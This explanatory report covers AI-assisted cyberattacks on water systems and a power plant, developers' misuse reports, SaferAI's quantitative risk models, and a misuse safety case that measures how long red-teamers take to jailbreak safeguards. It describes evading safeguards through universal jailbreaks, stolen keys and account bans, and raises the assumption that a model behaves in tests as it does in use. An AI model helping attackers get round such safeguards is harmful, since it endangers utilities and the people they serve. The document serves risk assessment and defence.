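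Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards as an explanation. This is only mildly encouraging, because the public could use Fable for about nine of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers, and few organisations had access to Mythos. Any misuse that went unnoticed would also be missing from the report.

Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It sometimes needs outside help. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user produced daily propaganda with Claude for a local radio station. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

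The analysis by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. An attacker who has broken into a utility's office computers has to move this way to reach the ones that control its pumps.

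OpenAI's reports include ordinary crimes such as scams and phishing. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to try to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing methods more efficient, and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned after their users sought help with phishing. Fluent messages help scammers, but it is hard to know how many victims would have ignored clumsier ones.

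Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on use of Google's model Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins to victims' networks. This gives Google a wider view than a developer that sees only its own model's users. Google has also reported its first case in which it believes AI helped develop an attacker's working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

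According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), Google reported in September that attackers were moving from simple prompts to more autonomous use of AI during live operations. Anthropic's cases suggest the same trend, so it is probably not limited to one company's customers.

### Attacks on water systems and a power plant

The attacks on infrastructure in 2026 took place during a war, after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February. In April, a joint US advisory blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for attacks on internet-connected industrial equipment, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Rockwell Automation, according to TechInformed. Greig reports that federal agencies extended the warning in July to PLCs from several other makers.

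Intruders attacked municipal water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, according to Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency (The Jerusalem Post, *Minnesota sees over 30 municipal water systems hacked, officials suspect Iran*). The attacks affected equipment at more than 30 community systems, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). By the end of the week, officials were investigating attacks on water and wastewater systems in at least seven states. By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions.

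Sabin reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials issued boil-water notices as a precaution. Utilities issue these notices when pressure drops because contaminants can then seep into the pipes, so a notice does not show that the water was unsafe. In Minnesota, officials had seen no sign of unsafe drinking water by July 31, according to SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, which draws on reporting by the Telegraph, reports that the intrusions also caused flooding and affected dozens of wastewater plants.

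Also in July, attackers reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Telegraph first reported this on August 22. The British government then confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said it had never put the wider energy system at risk. Officials have not identified the plant or explained how the attackers got in. The Financial Times described it as a peaker plant, a type that often runs for only a few hours a week, when other supply is short. A government source called its output "less than a rounding error" compared with the capacity of the grid.

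Some evidence points to Iran, but it is incomplete. In late July, US and state officials told reporters that Iranian hackers were probably behind the Minnesota attacks. The Next Web cites a CNBC report that three US agencies blamed Iran for the water attacks, but on August 20 *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iranian involvement as suspected. For the British plant, the Telegraph blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime, but the government had not formally blamed anyone.

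It is even less certain that one group attacked both countries. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had "medium confidence" that a single actor was responsible. He added that nobody had disclosed which devices the attackers reached in Britain. Without that information, the evidence for a link is mostly the timing and Iran's motive, and other groups could have taken advantage of the war.

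### AI-generated scripts aimed at controllers

On August 19, five US agencies issued advisory AA26-231A about attacks on a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers looked for poorly protected controllers that were reachable from the internet. The most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

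The attackers read data from the controllers and wrote data to them, which the agencies judged was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents among the possible results but does not report that the scripts caused any. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that such activity is "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half takes few resources. His company sells security tests for industrial systems and may benefit from such warnings, but the agencies were also worried about what would follow.

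According to the advisory, AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems, an unusually direct official claim of uplift. The claim is plausible, given how well models do in tests on such equipment. However, the advisory's technical account leaves out how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-generated and how long a person would have needed to write them, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate the size of the uplift.

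The advisory also does not say that the scripts caused the loss of pressure in any town. The Register, as cited by The Next Web, reported that most or all of the attacks on US utilities involved internet-connected PLCs, so the scripts and the water attacks may belong to the same campaign, though they may also be separate.

| Case | Established | Suspected or reported |
|---|---|---|
| US water systems | Intrusions in at least 12 states; pressure changes and boil-water notices in some towns | Iranian responsibility; flooding; use of AI |
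| British power plant | An incident at a small generator, with no risk to the wider system | A shutdown of four days; Iranian responsibility; the same attackers as in the US |
| Siemens controllers in the US | Attackers used AI-assisted tools to examine and test controllers | Preparation for later disruption; a link with the water attacks |

Neither the advisory nor the news reports on the water systems and the power plant name an AI model. The scripts could have come from a jailbroken public model, an open-weight model, or a public model that answered because the requests looked like ordinary automation work. Of these, a developer could readily fix only the jailbreak. Unusually, investigators could identify the model used in the January intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, which was Claude. That attacker failed to reach the controls.

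### Why these cases do not give a rate

These cases are a poor guide to how often misuse succeeds, because Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel that it found and says that they "aren't typical misuse". The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. Someone who tried 42 targets and got into none would probably not have appeared in the report, so one in three is likely to be well above the usual success rate.

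Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues scored each of the 832 banned accounts for risk, based on who the user was, how much the model contributed and what harm could follow. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone would explain the rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts and no better at catching the rest. That would be a large improvement in six months, so at least part of the rise probably reflects a change in what attackers were doing. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the effect of that selection is unknown.

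Developers cannot monitor open-weight models that people have downloaded, so their records miss some misuse. An attacker with a strong reason to hide might choose such a model even if it is less capable. Developers' reports therefore cannot show whether misuse is falling or moving to unmonitored models.

Stolen accounts hide misuse on closed models too. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Attackers may also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model.

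Adding up the developers' reports would not give a reliable count of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A single campaign could appear in several companies' reports, or in none if each company saw only a harmless-looking part. Companies also decide what to publish, so one that searches hard for misuse and reports it will appear to have more misuse than one that does neither.

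Victims' records also have gaps. A government source told the Telegraph that the British plant is well below the size at which operators must report cyber activity. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the NCSC is understood to have received no outage reports from regulated power station operators. An official count based on those operators' reports would have missed a shutdown that the government later acknowledged as an incident. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 attacks on critical national infrastructure in the year to June 2026, but nobody knows how many attempts failed unnoticed, or how many involved AI.

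Even a complete list of attacks involving AI would not measure the harm that AI added, because some of those attacks would have succeeded without it. Iran-linked hackers could already compromise controllers before this summer. The US alleges that the Iran-affiliated group CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in several infrastructure sectors in 2023. The war then gave such groups more reason to attack just as models were becoming more capable. The Next Web cites Israel's national cyber chief as saying that the country faced three times as many Iranian attacks in June as a year earlier. Some of the increase in attacks on water systems would probably have happened without AI, but the public evidence does not show how much.

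Undetected cases make misuse look rarer than it is, selecting notable cases makes it look more successful, and crediting AI with every attack it played a part in exaggerates the harm it adds. These biases do not necessarily cancel out. The incidents can still show that a kind of attack is possible, and they can inform a risk model if its assumptions about the missing cases are explicit.

### Outages mistaken for attacks

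The public can also suspect AI misuse when there is little evidence of it. Suppose 50 large organisations each have an average of one serious outage a year, and the outages are independent. By chance, there would be about four weeks a year with three or more outages. If a bank, a software company and an airport all had outages in such a week, after months of warnings about AI-assisted attacks, many people would suspect a common cause.

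Adding the three failures to a list of suspected AI attacks would make the list more alarming, because closing a large airport could disrupt far more people than a loss of water pressure in a small town.

An outage can also be connected to AI without being misuse. For example, a company might rush to install a patch for a flaw that a model had found, and the patch might break its systems. That would be a downside of models that can find flaws, but the company would have been trying to make its systems safer.

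Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant made the opposite mistake when they first blamed a contractor for an attack. Recording an outage as unexplained is safest until investigators find its cause.

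## How are the probability and harm of misuse estimated?

Because recorded incidents do not show how often misuse succeeds, researchers estimate the parts of the risk separately and then combine them. The nuclear industry has done this since the 1970s, when regulators needed probabilities for accidents that had hardly ever happened, but the practice is new for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on a best method, although the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti) notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber skills might lead to harm.

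### The four factors

In the formula for expected annual harm, splitting the number of attempts by attacker gives four factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance of success × harm per success

If 20 groups each attack 10 utilities a year, they make 200 attempts. With a 1% chance of success, two attempts succeed on average, and if each success causes $50 million in harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model then attracts five more groups, lets every group make 12 attempts a year and doubles the chance of success, the 25 groups make 300 attempts, of which six succeed on average. The expected harm is then $300 million a year, $200 million more than without the model.

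The extra attempts alone would have raised the harm to $150 million, and the better success rate alone to $200 million. Together they add more than the sum of the two increases, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Splitting the total this way shows which defence would help, because account bans mainly reduce attempts, patches reduce the chance of success, and staff who can run the pumps by hand reduce the harm from each successful attack.

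Two sets of misuse attempts can have the same expected annual harm but very different chances of at least one success. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. With 200 attempts a year at 1% and an average cost of $50 million per success, the expected harm is $100 million and the chance of at least one success is 87%. With four attempts a year at 1% and a cost of $2.5 billion per success, the expected harm is also $100 million, but the chance of any success is only about 4%.

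In their July 2026 estimate, Anterola and colleagues multiply the same quantities for each kind of attack, subtract the baseline, and add up the results.

### Why small gains multiply

The chance of success is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because an attack has several steps and all of them must work. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time (0.5^5). At 70% each, it succeeds 17% of the time. Making each step 1.4 times as likely to work therefore makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed.

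Improving only one of the five steps to 70% would raise the attack's chance of success to 4.4%. A model that helps a little with every step can therefore add more risk than one that helps a lot with one. The exception is an attack with one step much harder than the rest. If four steps work 90% of the time and the other works 5% of the time, the attack succeeds 3.3% of the time. Making the four easy steps certain to work raises this only to 5%, but improving the hard step to 50% raises it to 33%.

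When an estimate multiplies the chances of success at each step of an attack, each percentage has to be the chance that the step works once the earlier steps have worked. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong. In a two-step attack, half the attackers might be skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, which suggests that 25% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 41%, because most of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled, which raises the success rate at the second step to 82%.

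### SaferAI's method

The research organisation SaferAI published the most detailed attempt so far to apply this reasoning to AI misuse in two papers from December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps: choose scenarios, build a model of each, set the baseline, link the model to benchmark scores, ask experts how AI would change the factors, and simulate the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to cyberattacks.

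A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. For attackers, the researchers use a five-level scale from RAND that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They narrowed the 560 possible combinations to nine, mainly by selecting attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. They also excluded attacks on infrastructure by hobbyists, who generally lack the ability to carry them out. The man in the water example might therefore fall outside all nine scenarios, although one of the main effects of a model could be to enable people like him.

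To build each model, the researchers divide the attack into steps using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods grouped under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between computers. They include a step only if failing at it would end the attack. When an attacker can try several methods, the step succeeds if any one of them works. If trying one method rules out the others, the step's chance of success is that of the method chosen.

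### A baseline for ransomware

The baseline describes attacks without useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues give a full example for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They assume ten criminal groups of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year. They put a group's chance of success at 60% for getting in, 50% for running its software, 70% for gaining wider permissions, 65% for reaching other computers and 80% for doing the final damage. Together, these five steps have an 11% chance of success, and the remaining steps, such as copying data out of the network, lower it to 6.4%.

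The 2,000 attempts therefore produce 128 successes. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. This includes an average of $165,000 in ransom, because the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. The total comes to about $102 million a year.

The researchers checked whether these figures were plausible. The figures imply that each group takes in about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If the estimated 3,000 people in this line of crime all earned at the same rate, ransoms would total around $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis recorded worldwide for 2024. The match is fairly good for such rough inputs, but the comparison tests only the product of several factors, so an overestimate of one could cancel out an underestimate of another.

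Murray and colleagues also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, then sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This shows the reviewer could spot large errors, but not that the other nine figures were right.

### From benchmark scores to attacks

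Nobody has measured how much a given model changes most of these factors, so the researchers use benchmark scores as indirect evidence. For the cyber study, they chose two benchmarks from more than 20. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, the researchers ask experts a question like "If an AI can solve tasks up to this level of difficulty, how likely is this kind of attacker to get in?"

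The benchmarks used for these estimates are sometimes only weakly related to the activity being estimated. For example, Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. They acknowledge that Cybench is not ideal for this.

The researchers also had to approximate when they converted a score into a level of difficulty. The best system they knew of on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, and the ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI with a different mix of skills from the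 real one.

The researchers then connect the scores and factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another, as the benchmark score affects the chance of getting in. For example, an attacker might get in 60% of the time with a strong AI and 40% with a weak one. If strong and weak AIs are equally likely, the overall chance is 50%. Bayesian networks can also estimate causes from effects. If the attacker got in, the chance that the AI was strong rises from 50% to 60%. SaferAI's simplified networks don't support every calculation of this kind, but they can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

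*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting quantitative risk thresholds. Jackson and colleagues think the main advantages of these networks are that they show causes explicitly and can take in new evidence. The drawback is that a large network needs many estimates, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

### Asking experts, real and simulated

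SaferAI collected its estimates with a Delphi procedure, a structured way of combining experts' judgments. The experts first gave estimates separately. They then met online to discuss their differences, with help from skilled forecasters, and each gave a second estimate alone. Only the second estimates went into the model. Each consisted of a best guess, a plausible range, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within it.

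The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate the scenario's ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which meant making and explaining 50 estimates per round. The process takes weeks or months, so the nine experts estimated only the ransomware scenario.

Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of specialists, such as a malware analyst, and asked it to make each estimate from that person's point of view. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach in general, on the grounds that language models are trained on a wide range of text, have given well-calibrated answers on some forecasting tasks and cost much less than people. Unlike an election forecast, though, an estimate of how many attackers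 there would be if AI were slightly better at puzzles can't be checked against what happens.

### Simulating the total

Finally, the researchers combine the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random values many times and looking at the spread of results. For each draw, the computer picks one expert, takes a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies these values together. The cyber study used 100,000 draws for its published table of factors.

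The spread matters because the true expected harm could be far above the average estimate. For example, if the number of attempts is equally likely to be 100 or 500, the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and each success costs $1 million, the four possible combinations give expected harms of $1 million, $5 million, $5 million and $25 million. The average is $9 million, but there is a one in four chance that the true expected harm is $25 million.

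Sampling also handles lopsided ranges, where the average differs from the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If these values are 100, 200 and 1,000 attempts, the average is about 317.

The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm, not how much harm could vary by chance from year to year.

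### What the cyber study found

The study compares a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI with one in which they have full use of the best AI of 2025. It therefore estimates what AI in general adds before safeguards, rather than any single model. Its levels 1 to 5 come from RAND's scale.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated change in risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Increase, the largest of the nine |
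| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Increase |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | 2 | Increase |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against a smaller company | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | 4 | Increase |
| Sabotage of a large electricity company | 4 | Increase |
| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | 5 | Decrease |

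The increase for phishing is easy to believe, since models already write convincing messages and can research their targets. The two decreases are more doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead attackers who were already skilled, but Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. In the example with 317 attempts, a simulated expert might raise the best guess from 200 to 220 but give a range of only 150 to 300. The average would then fall to 222, even though the expert expected AI to help.

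None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would require more infrastructure and attract police attention. Anthropic's later reports of individual attackers handling dozens of victims suggest that this estimate was too low, at least for data theft.

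Human and simulated experts could be compared only on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and harm are each 60% lower, the total is 94% lower. Some human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

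The human figures may still be wrong. The average of the totals calculated from the human estimates was higher than three-quarters of those totals, so a minority of very high ones must have pulled it up. With only nine experts, one person can have a large effect. For example, if eight expect $200 million in harm and the ninth expects $5 billion, the average is $733 million. For one factor, an expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI.

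The simulated experts made a different mistake by lowering some of their estimates as the AI became more capable, even though the instructions said that an AI that could solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. The safest reading is that both groups expected AI to increase the risk from this kind of ransomware, but the size of that risk remains uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

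### The results for electricity companies

In both infrastructure scenarios, highly capable attackers want to be able to cause a blackout in a future crisis without provoking full-scale retaliation. They move from a company's office network to its control network, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015.

| | Smaller company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Typical target | A regional US distributor with about 500,000 customers | A US utility in several states with 7 to 9 million customers |
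| Defences | Compliant on paper but vulnerable in practice | Stronger, but uneven |
| Result of a successful attack | Tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days | About 1 million customers lose power |
| Number of attackers as AI improves | Smaller increase | Larger increase |
| Successful attacks per year as AI improves | Larger increase | Smaller increase |

With 2025 AI, the estimated risk rose for both companies. For the large company, the simulated experts consistently answered that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins. They predicted this would change once an AI could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, because it could then probably exploit flaws in real systems. The estimated total risk rose again at that level of capability.

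The last two rows of the table can both be true because better AI can attract more attackers to a target even if few of them succeed. If the number of attackers on the large company rose from four to eight, each making one attempt a year, and their chance of success rose from 1% to 1.2%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.04 to 0.096 a year. If the smaller company went from four attackers to six and their chance of success rose from 2% to 4%, the expected number would rise from 0.08 to 0.24. Murray and colleagues see the growing interest in large companies as a possible sign that AI lets attackers take on bigger targets, and they call for more direct modelling of this effect.

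These results are weaker evidence than the ones for ransomware, since no panel of human experts made the same estimates. The finding about the number of attackers also depends on the kind of quantity on which simulated and human experts differed most. If the simulated experts were too cautious here as well, the increase in risk to infrastructure is larger than the study's estimate. Neither benchmark was designed to test work with industrial equipment, so they inferred an AI's effect on a power company from its skill with ordinary software. PLCBench and AISI's Cooling Tower would be more relevant, but both results came after the study.

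The study also measures harm only in dollars. A death in a hospital without power would count only through its economic cost.

### Extreme attacks

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, starts with a level of harm and works out what an attack would have to do to cause it. To cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. GovAI estimates that this is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that estimate. If all 225,000 affected customers had lost power for six hours, the larger blackout would cause about 12,000 times as many hours of lost service, counting each customer as one person.

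GovAI finds no single technical step that limits such an attack. The main limit seems to be coordinating many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, so a high score on one test would be weak evidence that a model had removed this limit. GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier and may be more useful for deciding when developers should add protections.

The formula is also hardest to use for very large attacks. If a $100 billion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Incident records could not show which chance is closer to the truth, because even at the higher rate, a century would most likely pass without such an attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total harm where rare disasters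 cause much of it, and they recommend modelling those cases separately.

### What could make the estimates wrong

The baseline depends on incident records, which are patchy even for ordinary attacks. Even well-covered numbers change quickly, so an estimate can be out of date within a year. In surveys by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues use, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

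The study also keeps defences fixed while attackers get better AI. The researchers justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible if the defender is a town's water utility but less so if it is a large software company. Where defenders use the same AI to find and repair flaws, the estimates will be too high.

The study's estimates will also be too high for a well-protected model, because they assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities. The study suggests multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but leaves this factor out.

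Changes in the AI itself work in the other direction. The study's 2025 level used a Cybench score of 55% and a BountyBench score of 12.5%, and the researchers thought the BountyBench figure was already out of date. By July 2026, the best models solved nearly everything in Cybench, so it no longer distinguished between them. For the factors that depend on Cybench, the relevant estimates are now the study's higher ones, which described a hypothetical future AI. Any model stronger than that AI gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

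Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and deciding which defences to study first. Even a ranking of the nine scenarios needs some caution, because the ransomware estimates differed tenfold and eight scenarios have only simulated estimates.

### Is it better to ask for the total?

SaferAI summarised the work in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers described a new AI model to them and asked directly how much damage it would cause. Experts could then allow for things that the formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses leading victims to spend more on defence. The commenter also pointed out that experts who agree on every narrow question may still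 disagree about the total, because they doubt that the researchers chose the right risk model, and that this disagreement doesn't show in the result.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters, asking them to estimate the overall risk directly. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. That raises expected deaths from 300 a year to 1,500. Each answer can reflect everything the expert knows about attackers and defenders, but the fivefold increase alone does not show whether the experts expected more attempts or a higher success rate.

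SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that an explicit model shows where people disagree. If two experts give totals of $100 million and $1 billion, a breakdown might show that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and they could then look for evidence on that point. With only the totals, they might not discover that they had been imagining different attacks. The researchers also cited older studies in which detailed questions produced better estimates, but conceded that these findings might not apply to AI risk. They would like to try both approaches on the same scenario.

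That comparison would be more useful than further argument. For now, the commenter has the better case on accuracy where attackers and defenders react strongly to each other, because a fixed formula cannot account for those reactions. SaferAI is more convincing on learning from mistakes, and the history of nuclear safety gives some support to its position. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published the first large study of reactor accidents that used explicit probabilities. Critics disputed its numbers, and the regulator withdrew support for some of its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor faults of this kind.

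Misuse is harder to estimate than reactor failure because attackers can adapt to new safeguards, while a faulty valve doesn't respond to repairs elsewhere. SaferAI's models still make testable predictions. One model implies that each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, and that the rise will be large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appears, the estimate was probably too high, although better defences could also explain it.

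## How do safeguard tests become an estimate of remaining risk?

SaferAI's cyber study leaves out the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, so it can't show how much risk remains with them in place. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes estimating this from the time attackers spend trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker who succeeds after three months has three months less for the attack, and one who gives up after a month gets no help from the model.

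The method covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues keep the type of harm general, but some of their supporting evidence refers to making pathogens. The method suits slow projects of that kind better than it suits most hacking.

### Measuring the delay

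Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Red team members then try to get the protected model to answer them. Each answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The developer plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

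Account bans are tested separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines how much time to add. Experts then adjust that time to account for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

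### From delay to added risk

The developer also needs estimates of how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it. The calculation is then:

Added risk = attempts per year × harm per success × (average chance of success with the protected model − average chance without the model)

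The averages cover everyone who tries, from those who soon give up to those who continue for years. Safeguards delay success by adding the time needed to evade them. If three months of work with the unprotected model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another three months, the attacker needs six months to reach the same 2%.

The invented figures below assume that safeguards cost every attacker three months.

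| How long attackers persist | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 6 months | 15 | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 years | 5 | 2% | 15% | 14% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.115 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

The unprotected model adds 1.635 successes a year (1.75 − 0.115) and the protected one adds 0.885, so the safeguards remove about 46% of the added risk. If each success causes $5 million in harm, the residual misuse risk is about $4.4 million a year.

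The safeguards remove all of the added risk from people who give up after a month, about half from those who persist for six months, and only 8% from those who persist for two years. The five attempts by this last group account for about two-thirds of the remaining risk.

This pattern depends on attackers losing the three months only once, as when someone finds a universal jailbreak and then keeps using it. Safeguards that attackers have to evade again for every request hold back persistent attackers much more. Suppose these safeguards double the time all work takes. A two-year attempt then has the same chance of success as a one-year attempt with the unprotected model, perhaps 8%. If the one-month attackers still always fail, expected successes fall to 0.7 a year, and the safeguards remove 64% of the added risk.

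The formula can also overstate how well safeguards work. If evading them took two years, the formula would put the most persistent attackers' chance of success at zero, even though they have a 2% chance without the model. In practice, they would stop using the model, so the developer should never estimate a success rate with safeguards that is lower than the rate without the model.

### The safety case

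Clymer and colleagues use this estimate in a safety case about misuse. Its main claim, which depends on several supporting claims, is that the model with its safeguards adds no more expected harm than a threshold chosen in advance. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that such documents can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though they also list open questions about the method.

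| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of the capability evaluations |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| Red team members are more able on average than real novices, with at least equal resources and good reason to try hard | Hiring for skill, large payments for success, no shares in the company |
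| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that it has no plausible reason to behave differently |
| The risk calculation errs on the side of caution | Expert judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | Company policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company policy, and no outsider likely to be able to remove them |

Only some of this is test evidence. Much of the rest is expert opinion or a promise by the company.

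The claim about the red team has the most detailed support. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a useful order. Testers can also search online for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. The developer pays contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

However, the claim compares average testers with average novices, and a jailbreak can spread. If one gifted outsider finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, thousands of unskilled people can use it. A red team that is better than nearly all attackers could still miss that jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by continuing the tests after release, so the claim about the red team depends on the quality of those later tests.

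### Which broken assumption would do most damage?

Changing one assumption at a time in the invented example shows how much depends on each.

| What turns out to be wrong | Successes added per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 |
| Five of the one-month attackers persist for two years | 1.485 |
| The safeguards cost attackers no time | 1.635 |
| The model doubles the number of attempts, in the same proportions | 1.885 |
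| A skilled group that the case left out also uses the model | The equivalent of 5.885 |

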